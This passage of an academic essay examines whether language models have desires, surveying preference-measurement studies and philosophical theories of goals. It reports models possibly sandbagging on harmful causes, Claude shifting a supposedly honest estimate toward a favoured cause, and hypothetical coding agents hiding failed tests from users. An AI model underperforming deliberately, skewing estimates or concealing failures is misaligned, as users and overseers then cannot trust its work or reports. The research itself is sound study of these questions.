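Butlin's distinction between agency and desire starts from how systems learn. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system is given the right output for each training input, as when an image classifier learns from labelled photographs. Both methods teach a system to respond selectively to its inputs, which was enough for agency on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account. Butlin holds that only reinforcement learning produces agents, because only it is sensitive to the *instrumental value* of outputs, or how far they help to achieve a goal.

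The university course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explain how Butlin later applied this test to language models. A chatbot without post-training is a borderline case. A chatbot trained with rewards passes, with the reservation that the rewards are for single answers and not whole conversations. Butlin also counts the 25 inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town, as agents. Each is a language model with a memory and a written list of goals. One, whose list included planning a Valentine's Day party, invited others and collected their suggestions.

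Butlin doubts that these characters desire anything, and his reason draws on Warren Quinn's example of Radioman. Radioman has a mental state that, together with his beliefs, makes him turn on any radio he finds. He sees nothing good in having radios on, and the habit is unconnected to anything else he cares about. Most of us would hesitate to say that he wants the radios on, although his state leads to action in the usual way.

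Because of cases like this, Butlin requires desires to guide practical reasoning and to form a coherent set through learning. A model that only imitates the way people with goals write would not be reasoning from goals of its own. People's goals become coherent when, for example, frustration leads them to give up one of two incompatible ambitions. By contrast, the Smallville characters' periodic reflection changes their memories but not their goals. Post-training may come closer to this kind of learning, since the same rewards shape a model's honesty and its tact, and training can adjust each to fit the other.

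It is debatable whether Butlin's conditions are necessary for desire or merely typical of human desires. Anyone who lived with Radioman would need to know that he turns on radios, whatever we call the state that makes him do it. Experiments on language models have mostly tested whether a preference moves the model to act at all, which is a weaker requirement than Butlin's conditions.

### Fitting utilities to choices

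Much of this work builds on the method for measuring preferences in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed models two at a time. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders to cancel out any tendency to pick the first option.

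They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. In a *Thurstonian* model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The function Φ turns 0 into a probability of 0.5 and large positive numbers into probabilities near 1. Suppose the average utility is 1.2 for a newspaper correcting a false story, 0.6 for the parrot and 0 for a broken vase, and every variance is 0.5, so that the square root is 1. The model should then choose the correction over the parrot, and the parrot over the vase, with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73 per cent of the time. It should choose the correction over the vase with probability Φ(1.2), or about 88 per cent of the time. If it instead chose the vase over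 the correction in most trials, no set of averages would fit all three results. A good fit therefore suggests that the choices belong to one consistent ranking.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, and found that a utility function fit the preferences of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. Probes could predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations, more accurately in larger models.

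Some rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones, although the model might deny any such preference if asked outright. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

Coherence alone doesn't show that a model's ranking guides its actions. A well-read person could rank the same 500 outcomes consistently, and as most people would, without caring about any of them. Mazeika and colleagues also asked some open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a Boston museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time, but these answers are still only reports of preferences.

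### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They fitted utilities for seven models (DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus) in four domains: saving the lives of people of various religions, saving the lives of people from various countries, saving the lives of animals of various species, and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model in every domain.

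The models then entered writing contests. In an example from *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, a model has to argue that cities should replace street parking with bike lanes. If the essay wins, a sponsor will pay for a project that should save 60 giant pandas. A second prompt differed only in offering an outcome from the bottom third of the model's ranking instead of the top third. The other tasks were writing abstracts for grant proposals, reporting what went wrong in a technical incident, and translating from Chinese. With 75 pairs for every combination of model, task and domain, the study produced 8,400 pairs of texts.

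A panel of three other language models compared the texts in each pair without seeing what the sponsor had offered. More than half of the comparisons ended in a tie, leaving 3,865 with a winner. The table gives the results, excluding ties, for this comparison and four others that used the same tasks.

| First text written with | Second text written with | Wins for the first text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
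| A preferred outcome | A dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| A preferred outcome | The ordinary contest prompt | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| A plea for maximum effort | The ordinary contest prompt | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful cause | A contest with no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for them. The interval still allows for a small effect, up to a win rate of about 54 per cent, but this is much smaller than the effect of telling a model to try harder.

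The result would mean little if the models always wrote as well as they could, or if the judges couldn't tell good work from mediocre work. The plea for effort rules out both possibilities. It improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, even though the prompts with and without it offered the same reward, funding for care at a children's hospital. The improvement was also measurable in the texts themselves, since the plea made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, whereas a preferred outcome added fewer than two words.

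Zhou and Ackerman also considered whether the outcomes were attractive enough to motivate the models. Larger gaps in utility did not reliably lead to more wins, and the models did no better even with the prospect of saving 1,000 people than with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

### Worse writing for harmful causes

An outcome changed the quality of the writing only in the last row of the table. One of the harmful causes was research into biological weapons that target particular ethnic groups, and some models refused to write for such a sponsor. After Zhou and Ackerman removed the refusals, the remaining texts lost about 60 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. The models had evidently processed what the sponsor would fund, so they can't simply have ignored the paragraph about the sponsor in the main experiment.

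The post adds a detail that fits this. Preferred outcomes did win more often, about 57 per cent of the time, in the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps. That advantage came entirely from the political policies and seems to have arisen because models wrote worse for policies they ranked very low, not better for ones they ranked high.

This looks like sandbagging, in which a system deliberately performs below its ability, but the cause may be less purposeful. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt about ethnic weapons may trigger a weakened form of refusal, with shorter and less careful text, whether or not the model expects this to keep the weapons from being built.

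Reversing the contest would help separate the two explanations. If the sponsor funded the weapons only when the essay lost, a model that wanted to prevent them would have to write well, while a model whose writing suffers whenever a prompt mentions something terrible would still write badly. The reversed contest would therefore test whether the aversion combines with a belief about consequences, as a desire must.

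### When reports do predict behaviour

Other researchers have found closer connections between what models report and what they do. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of more than 1,300 tasks. The models rated explaining code high and counting to a billion low, and they gave similar ratings when asked again.

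In separate sessions, the models were told to choose one of two tasks and carry it out. They tended to pick the one they had rated higher. When a model made the same choice both times it saw a pair, the chosen task had scored 12 points higher on average. However, Nahum and colleagues stopped each model after it announced its choice, so the experiment recorded only what the models said they would do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models perform the tasks they picked, and the models still had stable preferences. For example, they avoided tedious work and preferred tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they write when left to themselves.

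The ratings also correlated with how well the models performed, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.41. Results for people are similar, but they come from different tasks. A model may report low motivation to count to a billion because it can't finish. The rating would then predict performance without affecting it. Some of the ratings seem to come from human writing about motivation. For example, the models reported being highly motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter, which none of them could do.

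Nahum and colleagues looked for causes by adding sentences to the prompts. Telling a model that its effort would make no real difference reduced both its reported motivation and the quality of its work. Offering $1,000 raised the reported motivation, but incentives and encouragement had mixed effects on the work. These results agree fairly well with those of the contests. The discouraging sentence also told the model that there was no point in trying hard, so it was much like the opposite of Zhou and Ackerman's plea for effort.

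*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of behaviour in five frontier models from two unnamed providers. The models ranked donation recipients and, in separate conversations, advised a user which of two recipients to give to. Their advice followed their own rankings almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. This might show only that models answer similar questions similarly, since "Which should I choose?" is close to "Which do you prefer?"

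The refusals are stronger evidence because nobody had asked for them. All five models more often declined to advise on recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Three of them also gave different reasons, nearly always calling the choice personal when they refused to advise on their favourites, but often claiming to be neutral when they refused to advise on the recipients they liked least.

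Slama and colleagues then told the models that a user would donate the winnings from a quiz. Two models answered slightly more accurately when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, one answered less accurately, and two showed no reliable difference. On harder tasks that required several steps and tool use, preferences had no detectable effect on any model.

*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) suggests that models can keep their opinions out of an answer if the request calls for it. Every model in the study would argue faithfully for either side of a question, but its own position influenced its answers more when a user asked for advice about a real decision. How closely reports match conduct can also depend on what is at stake. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers about their preferences to predict the outcomes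 of games the models played. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would win for themselves.

### Honest estimates of giraffe spots

The strongest evidence that preferences can influence a model's work comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). In one task, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that the answer will decide a bet, with money going to a good cause if the estimate is on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it is on the other. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that helped the good cause.

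The good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was 40 million or less. A summary of the model's reasoning starts at 54 million, then moves to 48 million, which the model describes as its honest answer regardless of the framing, then to 41 million, and ends at 36 million. A Qwen model, by contrast, wrote openly that it should aim for the side that supported the good cause.

This bears directly on whether a model values honesty. If asked during the task whether it was trying to be honest, Claude would probably have said yes, but its estimate still shifted. It may have had a real desire for honesty that was outweighed by a stronger desire to help the good cause, or its statements about honesty may have had no influence on the number. The finding that longer reasoning went with less bias gives some support to the first interpretation, since reasoning would give a desire for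 honesty more opportunity to affect the estimate.

Betley and colleagues inferred the models' moral values partly from the biases those values were supposed to explain. They avoided this problem in another task by asking for the preferences separately. Models rated leisure activities, and in a new conversation had to pick one of two activities at random for a user. GPT-5.5's picks correlated with its ratings at about 0.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's at about 0.6. When the models could use a coin-flipping tool, the correlation almost disappeared.

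An exploratory experiment also found that models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This finding conflicts with the contest findings more directly than the giraffe findings do, because it concerns how hard a model works rather than which answer it gives.

### Why didn't the preferred outcomes help?

The models may not have believed that the sponsor was real. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* answers that the harmful causes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did have an effect, and that in their written reasoning the models took the contest at face value much more often than they questioned it. The first point is weaker than the second. A trained aversion to weapons might affect a model's writing even if the model thought the story was invented, since developers also train models to refuse harmful requests presented as fiction.

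Alternatively, the models may already have been doing their best. The plea for effort rules this out for the four writing tasks, but not for the others. Zhou and Ackerman tried a similar plea on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, and scores did not improve. The same may be true of Slama and colleagues' harder tasks, in which case even a strong preference could not have improved the models' performance.

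Preferences may also have had little effect in the contests because trying harder would have raised the chance of winning only slightly. If effort raises that chance from 10 to 15 per cent, the rule for desires implies that the motivation to try harder is only a twentieth of the desire's strength. In the giraffe task, moving the estimate across the threshold determines where the money goes, so the motivation to move it equals the desire's full strength. This would explain how preferences could bias an estimate and leave an essay unchanged. But even a weak motivation should be enough if the model has no reason against trying harder, and it is unclear what such a reason would be.

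Other desires may also compete with the preference a model reports. A conscientious translator does equally careful work for a charity she loves and one she finds pointless, because she also wants to serve every client properly. Models trained to be helpful might do the same. Zhou and Ackerman did not run the contest with people, so we do not know whether human writers would have done better for the pandas.

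Finally, the preferences may be inert, as Zhou and Ackerman tend to think. They conclude that forced choices do not reveal desires of the kind that motivate animals, and that misaligned rankings are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion seems right as a warning, since a coherent ranking is not enough to show that a model will act on it. But the evidence does not fully support the second, because preferences do seem to affect advice, refusals and estimates, which can do harm without any extra effort from the model.

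The choice of models also limits what these studies can show. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced models because of the cost, and Nahum and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o. Slama and colleagues tested frontier models but kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. Betley and colleagues tested flagships from the first half of 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, and found that effects differed a good deal between developers. *AI Revealed Preferences* reports that preferences become stronger and more coherent as models become more capable, so failing to find an effect in less capable models is weak evidence about more capable ones.

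### A ranking that moves nothing

Suppose a model consistently ranks telling a user an unwelcome truth above leaving them comfortably misinformed, but this ranking never affects what it writes, even when one sentence would correct the user. On prototype theory, the model may well have the concept HONESTY, since it sorts cases as people do. It also judges honesty to be good, which is one typical feature of wanting, but it lacks the disposition to act that a conceptual goal requires.

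Theory-theory gives a clearer answer. In Lewis's scheme, a state is a desire for honesty only if it combines with beliefs to produce honest acts. The ranking does not do this, so even if it is sensible, it is not a desire for honesty. Some other state might play the role of a desire. In Zhou and Ackerman's contests, instructions influenced the models' behavior far more reliably than outcomes did, so a desire to follow the prompt is a better candidate than a desire to save pandas.

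An inferentialist would ask what the model committed itself to by choosing "A". If it had said in conversation that it cared about users knowing the truth, a misled user could object that it had not acted accordingly. On this view, the model would have the concept but fail to honour its commitment. A forced choice is a poor basis for the same objection, because the model had to pick a letter and could not explain or qualify its answer.

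According to conceptual role semantics, the model can fully possess HONESTY, since the con artist does. It is harder to say whether the model has BETTER, the concept its ranking seems to express. Those who follow Wedgwood in treating motivation as part of possessing an evaluative concept would say that the model ranks outcomes by something like WHAT PEOPLE CALL BETTER. Those who think an amoralist is possible would say that the model sincerely judges some outcomes to be better but does not care. An interpretationist would credit the model with a preference only as far as this helps predict what it does, which here means how it answers more questions of the same kind.

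According to teleosemantics, a state's function depends on its history, so it matters how a model acquired its ranking of outcomes. Developers have probably never rewarded a model for saving pandas, so a state that ranks pandas highly need not have the function of getting them saved. Developers do train models to avoid helping with weapons, and the outcome that changed how well the models wrote involved weapons. This suggests that training explains which preferences affect behavior, though *AI Revealed Preferences* found some that affect choices and that no training objective seems to explain. Developers also deliberately reward honesty, so a model could have a motive to be honest that affects its behavior even if the outcomes in Zhou and Ackerman's contests did not.

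## Can a goal be read from behaviour, or must it be found inside the model?

The writing contests and the giraffe estimates tested whether a model's preferences change what it does. Suppose researchers found a preference for honesty that reliably changed what a model did in every setting they tried. Some philosophers would conclude that the model wants to be honest, because on their view wanting something is just behaving in ways that the want explains. Others would treat the behaviour as evidence of a state inside the model that represents honesty and steers what it writes.

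The first view is interpretationism, which Davidson and Dennett developed in the early 1970s. Under the four accounts of concepts, we first establish what it takes to have HONESTY and then ask whether the concept serves as a goal. An interpretationist can instead start by asking whether "it wants its answers to be honest" explains the model's behaviour well. If it does, then on this view the model has that desire, along with whatever grasp of honesty the desire requires.

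### When an explanation is good enough

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald judge explanations that appeal to goals by their accuracy, power and tractability. The predictions should be mostly right, cover many situations that we can describe in advance, and be easy to work out. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict its fall, because we can't tell beforehand when it will want this. If a colleague wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy some, won't want more after several cups, and may well want it again tomorrow. Physics could in principle predict her movements more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

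Language models seem closer to the colleague. If a user mentions that Lu is a professor of French history, a model will say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. It is much easier to explain this by saying that the model believes Lu is a professor and knows what professors do than by describing its weights and training data. This explanation can still work when the model makes some things up. If it invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can still predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if its answers about everything contradicted one another, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs.

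An attribution that comes naturally can also fail this standard. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, might convince a user for an hour that it has thoughts of its own. But it has no beliefs by this standard, because a lookup table explains its replies, including its mistakes, better than beliefs would.

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism credits artificial systems with too many mental states. The obvious example is a thermostat, since "it wants the room at 20 degrees" is accurate and easy to use. An interpretationist can reply that this description adds little, because a simple account of the switch predicts almost all the same behaviour just as easily. The reply is weaker for a chess program, because nobody could follow its calculations, so interpretationists may have to accept that the program wants to win. This would not alarm Lederman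 and Mahowald, who hold that having desires requires neither consciousness nor intelligence.

An interpreter has to attribute beliefs and desires together, as in Lewis's scheme. A coding agent that reports success after a failed test may want to mislead the user, or it may believe that the test passed and want to be honest. The interpreter needs to observe more behaviour to choose between these explanations.

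### A name that nobody had used before

Lederman and Mahowald's comparison of a model to a library or a photocopier belongs to a view they call *bibliotechnism*, on which models have no attitudes and their text has meaning only because it derives from meaningful human text. They show that the view can explain a good deal, including how sentences that nobody has written before can have meaning. The model copies individual words from meaningful text, and how it combines them depends on whether that text was intelligible. A program that drew words at random could also produce a sensible sentence, but only by accident.

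New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had used it for him before. In a second example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, then names and describes its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

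On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for somebody or something. If models have intentions, it is easy to explain how they can introduce names. If they don't, the name's meaning must come from a person, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

- **The raters in post-training.** Models without this training can probably invent names too.
- **The developers.** One team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if the name referred to Robespierre in one case and not in the other.
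- **The user.** The prompt could come from a random text generator, with nobody intending anything by it.
- **The reader.** If being useful to a reader were enough, a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain would be speaking English.

The second reply is the weakest. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the view that design gives a model's outputs their meaning, and anyone who thinks history determines content already accepts that identical systems can differ in what their states are about. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the view that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody, so they present the example as some evidence, not proof, that models have attitudes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reverse the argument and conclude that models' outputs lack meaning because models lack intentions.

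Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the model has a modest goal. The aim of using a new name for Robespierre lasts a few paragraphs, and a model could have thousands of such aims without any lasting concern for honesty.

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a position that Goldstein, in a comment on the Substack blog pauldfr, calls "objective interpretationism". They defend what some people call "as if" mental states, but deny that these are any less real than other mental states. To find out what ChatGPT wants, an interpretationist would compare how well whole hypotheses explain its behaviour. "It wants to predict the next word" does little to explain why it declines some requests. "It wants to please the user" explains its flattery but not its unwelcome corrections. "It wants to help and to be honest" may explain both the help and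 the corrections, but then the flattery counts as a lapse, and too many lapses would favour the first two hypotheses.

### Taking ordinary descriptions at face value

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think we can learn what models are like with much less theory. They start from things that any user can observe. ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. When someone tells it that Gareth Evans, not John McDowell, wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, it admits the mistake and corrects it. They then argue in steps:

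1. Anything that answers questions performs actions.
2. Anything that performs actions has intentions.
3. Anything that has intentions has the goal of realising them.

Cappelen and Dever argue by similar steps from answers to knowledge and from knowledge to belief, and conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent. For their argument, an action only has to be strong evidence of an intention, as it is when we watch a stranger cross the road. None of these connections has to hold by necessity.

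They reject two common ways of dismissing what users observe. One is to call a model just autocomplete, a version of the redescription fallacy. The other is to point to a model's mistakes, but children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that children have no minds.

The obvious objection is that saying ChatGPT "understands" and "answers" questions assumes what the argument is supposed to prove, since a sceptic would say only that it produces text we read as an answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that we are far more confident that people can talk about Paris than we are of any theory of how they do it, and that hundreds of millions of users now have similar evidence about ChatGPT. But ELIZA's users would have described it in the same terms. Cappelen and Dever can point to the enormous range of things ChatGPT does that ELIZA could not, but they would then be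 comparing explanations of behaviour, much as an interpretationist would.

Honesty is harder to judge from behaviour. We can see fairly easily that a model has answered a question, but whether it answered honestly depends on what it believed. People can sincerely judge a speaker to be honest and be wrong, as a con artist's victims are.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They express a possible goal as a utility function U, which gives each action a score. Then they ask how much better we could predict a system's actions by assuming that it favours high-scoring ones than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n actions, their measure amounts to this:

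P(a) = e^(βU(a)) ÷ (the sum of e^(βU(b)) over all n actions b)

G(U) = the average of log₂ P(a) − log₂(1/n), using the β that makes this average highest

The number β measures how strictly the system follows the goal. When β is 0, the system chooses at random, and when β is high, it nearly always takes the best action. If G is 0, predicting the system's behaviour from the goal is no better than guessing. With two actions to choose from, G can be at most 1.

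Suppose a coding agent finds a failed test and can either report it or hide it. It reports the failure 9 times out of 10 when the user will read the log, but only 3 times out of 10 when the user won't look and is hoping for good news. The two situations are equally common. An agent that wants to be honest should always report the failure, which fits 60 per cent of these choices and gives a G of 0.03. An agent that wants approval should report only the failures the user would discover, which fits 80 per cent and gives a G of 0.28, so approval explains the choices much better.

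The result depends on which goals we consider. A utility function that gives weight to approval, and more weight when the user checks, scores 0.32. If we could adjust the utility function freely enough, we could fit almost any regular habit, and the highest-scoring goal might only redescribe what the agent did.

A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. An agent that wants to find every error but can't read the log properly will look half-hearted. Everitt and colleagues therefore asked in 2025 how far language models use the abilities they have. They tested the skills that a task requires separately, estimated how well each model could do if it used them fully, and compared this with its actual performance. In simplified form:

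goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score its abilities allow − random score)

If random choices score 20, a model that could score 80 but scores 50 gets a goal-directedness score of 0.5, while a weaker model that could score 50 and scores 45 gets 0.83. The weaker model does worse at the task but uses more of its ability. Everitt and colleagues found that most models were not fully goal-directed and that their goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks. The score measures how fully a model pursues the goal an experimenter has given it, but not whether it has other goals of its own.

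Rajcic and Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Goals are often underspecified. The goal "be honest" doesn't specify how much detail a report needs, so two observers could score the same report differently. Goals can also be coarse, so that many different actions satisfy them equally well. An observer may also be uncertain about the situation and the agent's view of it. When several agents work together, one may delay its report because another has asked it to wait, and it is hard to tell whose goal the delay serves.

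Bellot and colleagues proved in 2025 that even when an agent's choices follow a consistent model of the world, its past behaviour only narrows down what it will do in a new environment, because different beliefs can lead to the same actions in familiar conditions. Suppose two agents both want satisfied users, but one believes that accurate reports satisfy people and the other believes that polished reports do. They will behave identically as long as the accurate reports are also the polished ones, but will act differently the first time a false report is more polished than a true one.

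Experiments can reveal more about an agent's goal than passive observation can. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an observer who can design the agent's environments can in principle identify its goal from its behaviour. But the agent must also see everything relevant, always act optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, which no language model does.

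### Looking for the state itself

One way to avoid these limits is to look for the agent's beliefs and goals directly. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call the view behind this approach *representationalism* and associate it with Fodor and Dretske. On this view, a desire is an internal state that represents something and has the right effects. They examine five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. The two that matter most here are that the state must carry information about what it represents and that it must help cause the system's behaviour.

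Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a network trained on Othello. Probes of its activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. That satisfies the first condition. The second requires an intervention, as it did with grammatical number. They conclude that language models represent the world. They are less sure that models have desires, because a small change in wording can make a model behave quite differently, and a state that guides behaviour only under some wordings may not count as a desire. Still, they think the question will be easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because we have complete access to a model's internals but limited evidence about its behaviour.

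The philosopher David Chalmers calls the wider project *propositional interpretability*, explaining what an AI system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions. Its most ambitious form would be a "thought log" that recorded everything relevant that a system believed, wanted or intended over time. For a coding agent, part of the log might read "believes that test seven failed; wants the user to know; intends to mention it in the summary". Current probes fall well short of this. A probe that detects the topic of honesty doesn't show whether the model wants to be honest, believes that it has been, or has merely noticed that the user mentioned the subject.

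### A small model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues studied both the behaviour and the internals of one agent. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, square grids written out as text, from 7 to 15 squares wide and with varying numbers of walls. The prompt told the model to reach a goal square, and it moved one square at a time. It could see the whole grid, so the researchers could always calculate the best moves.

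The agent made a best move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. It always made a best move on grids without walls, but did so only 66.6 per cent of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its accuracy, so the agent did not simply head for one side, as the CoinRun agents did.

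Some of the grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent on matching grids without a key.

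An interpretationist might credit the agent with a weak desire for keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress from text about games, and that the prompt's instruction did not always override this association. The two descriptions predict much the same moves. Similarly, a model told to be accurate might drift towards things that usually accompany good answers, such as a confident tone, and we would not be able to say whether it wanted to sound confident.

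To find out how the agent represented the grid, the researchers trained probes to read the content of each square from the agent's activations. A probe with one hidden layer was right about 70 per cent of the time, while a simpler linear probe was right only 39 per cent of the time. The decoded maps usually placed the goal within two steps of its true position but were poor at showing walls. The maps became less accurate after the agent had reasoned about its move, but a second probe became better at predicting that move. Its accuracy was 42 per cent before the reasoning and 66 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

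When Arghal and colleagues checked the agent's mistakes against the decoded maps, they found that, on average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures came from a faulty picture of the grid, not from a lack of commitment to the goal. We would say the same of someone who walks the wrong way because their map is old.

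The figure needs some care because a wrong map will make some bad moves look right by luck. If the goal lies diagonally across open floor, for example, two of the four possible moves lead towards it. The real grid also explained the agent's moves better overall than the decoded map did, which is surprising if the agent was following the map. The researchers attribute this to having reduced a blurred map to a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

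Attempts to change the agent's picture of the grid were less successful. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the agent's activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. This affected its choice of move only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing them in a single layer at the places where they had trained the probes had no effect. The activations there carried information about the grid, but the experiment did not show that the agent used it. The agent may have relied on copies elsewhere.

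Even a complete success would have revealed the agent's beliefs about where the goal square was, not its desire to get there. The prompt supplied the goal, and the researchers inferred from how the agent's moves fitted the map that it was pursuing that goal. Likewise, we would need to know what a model believes before we could tell whether it was trying to be honest.

### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes may not even show what a model believes. They draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and *accepting* it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent, and reason from this while she prepares the defence, without believing it. Her belief changes with the evidence and stays the same from one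 setting to another, while what she accepts can change with what is at stake.

A probe that separates true sentences from false ones could be detecting either belief or acceptance, since both affect what a thinker says next. The difference matters for honesty. If the barrister tells a friend over dinner that her client is innocent, she is not being honest, although she has accepted it all day. A model that has accepted a claim for a task could mislead a user in the same way, and a probe might still classify the claim as one the model takes to be true.

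It can also be hard to tell which concept a probe has found. Experts believe most true sentences, so a probe trained to detect truth may detect expert belief instead, or the reverse. In the Othello research, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers described the pieces as black and white or as the player's own and the opponent's. An early probe for truth, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not". Later probes have overcome many of these problems, but Friedman and Duede see no agreement yet on whether language models have beliefs.

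They want researchers to study behaviour first, across many settings that vary the evidence and the practical stakes separately. Suppose a coding agent has some evidence that a test passed. We could tell it that the product launch depends on the test, which gives it no new information about the result. We could also show it a log that records a failure. If the agent believed that the test had passed, only the log should change its mind. If it had merely accepted that the test had passed, the higher stakes alone might make it stop relying on the result and run the test again.

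Friedman and Duede raise similar doubts about desires and intentions. Even perfect access to a model's internals might be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out what it desires, because some typical features of desire, such as what captures a system's attention, may show up best in how it behaves when its surroundings change. The evidence for intentions is also partial. Given a few examples of a task, a model forms an internal "function vector" that represents the task and causes the model to continue performing it. They report an argument by Williams that such states have some, but not all, of the features of intentions.

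These arguments are compatible with looking inside the model. A researcher could run both versions of the test experiment and observe the agent's internal state as well as its replies. Friedman and Duede propose combining behavioural tests with internal methods, so they disagree with most representationalists mainly about which should come first.

### What evidence each position would accept

| Position | Evidence that a model wants to be honest | Evidence against |
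|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | The desire predicts its behaviour well in many new situations | A rival goal or a simple mechanism predicts it better |
| Cappelen and Dever | Users can see that it answers, corrects itself and keeps to its plans | Strong reasons to withdraw those descriptions |
| Representationalism | An internal state represents honesty and, together with beliefs, steers what the model writes | No such state exists, or changing it makes no difference |
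| Friedman and Duede | Its behaviour follows the right pattern as evidence and stakes vary, and internal findings fit | The pattern appears only in a narrow range of settings |

The positions differ most clearly when a model passes every behavioural test for honesty but researchers can't find any state that represents honesty. An interpretationist would say that the model wants to be honest, since Lederman and Mahowald require no particular internal state corresponding to the goal. A representationalist would suspect that the model has a collection of separate habits that happen to agree so far. The difference matters in practice because separate habits are more likely to stop agreeing in an unfamiliar situation than habits produced by a single state. So an interpretationist also has a reason to study the model's internals, as evidence about behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

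### Whose goal is it?

In the sentence "The model wants to be honest", "the model" could refer to at least three things. One is the trained network, which thousands of people may be using at once. Another is a single conversation, with its own instructions and history. The third is the assistant character, the helpful figure that post-training produces and that appears in most conversations.

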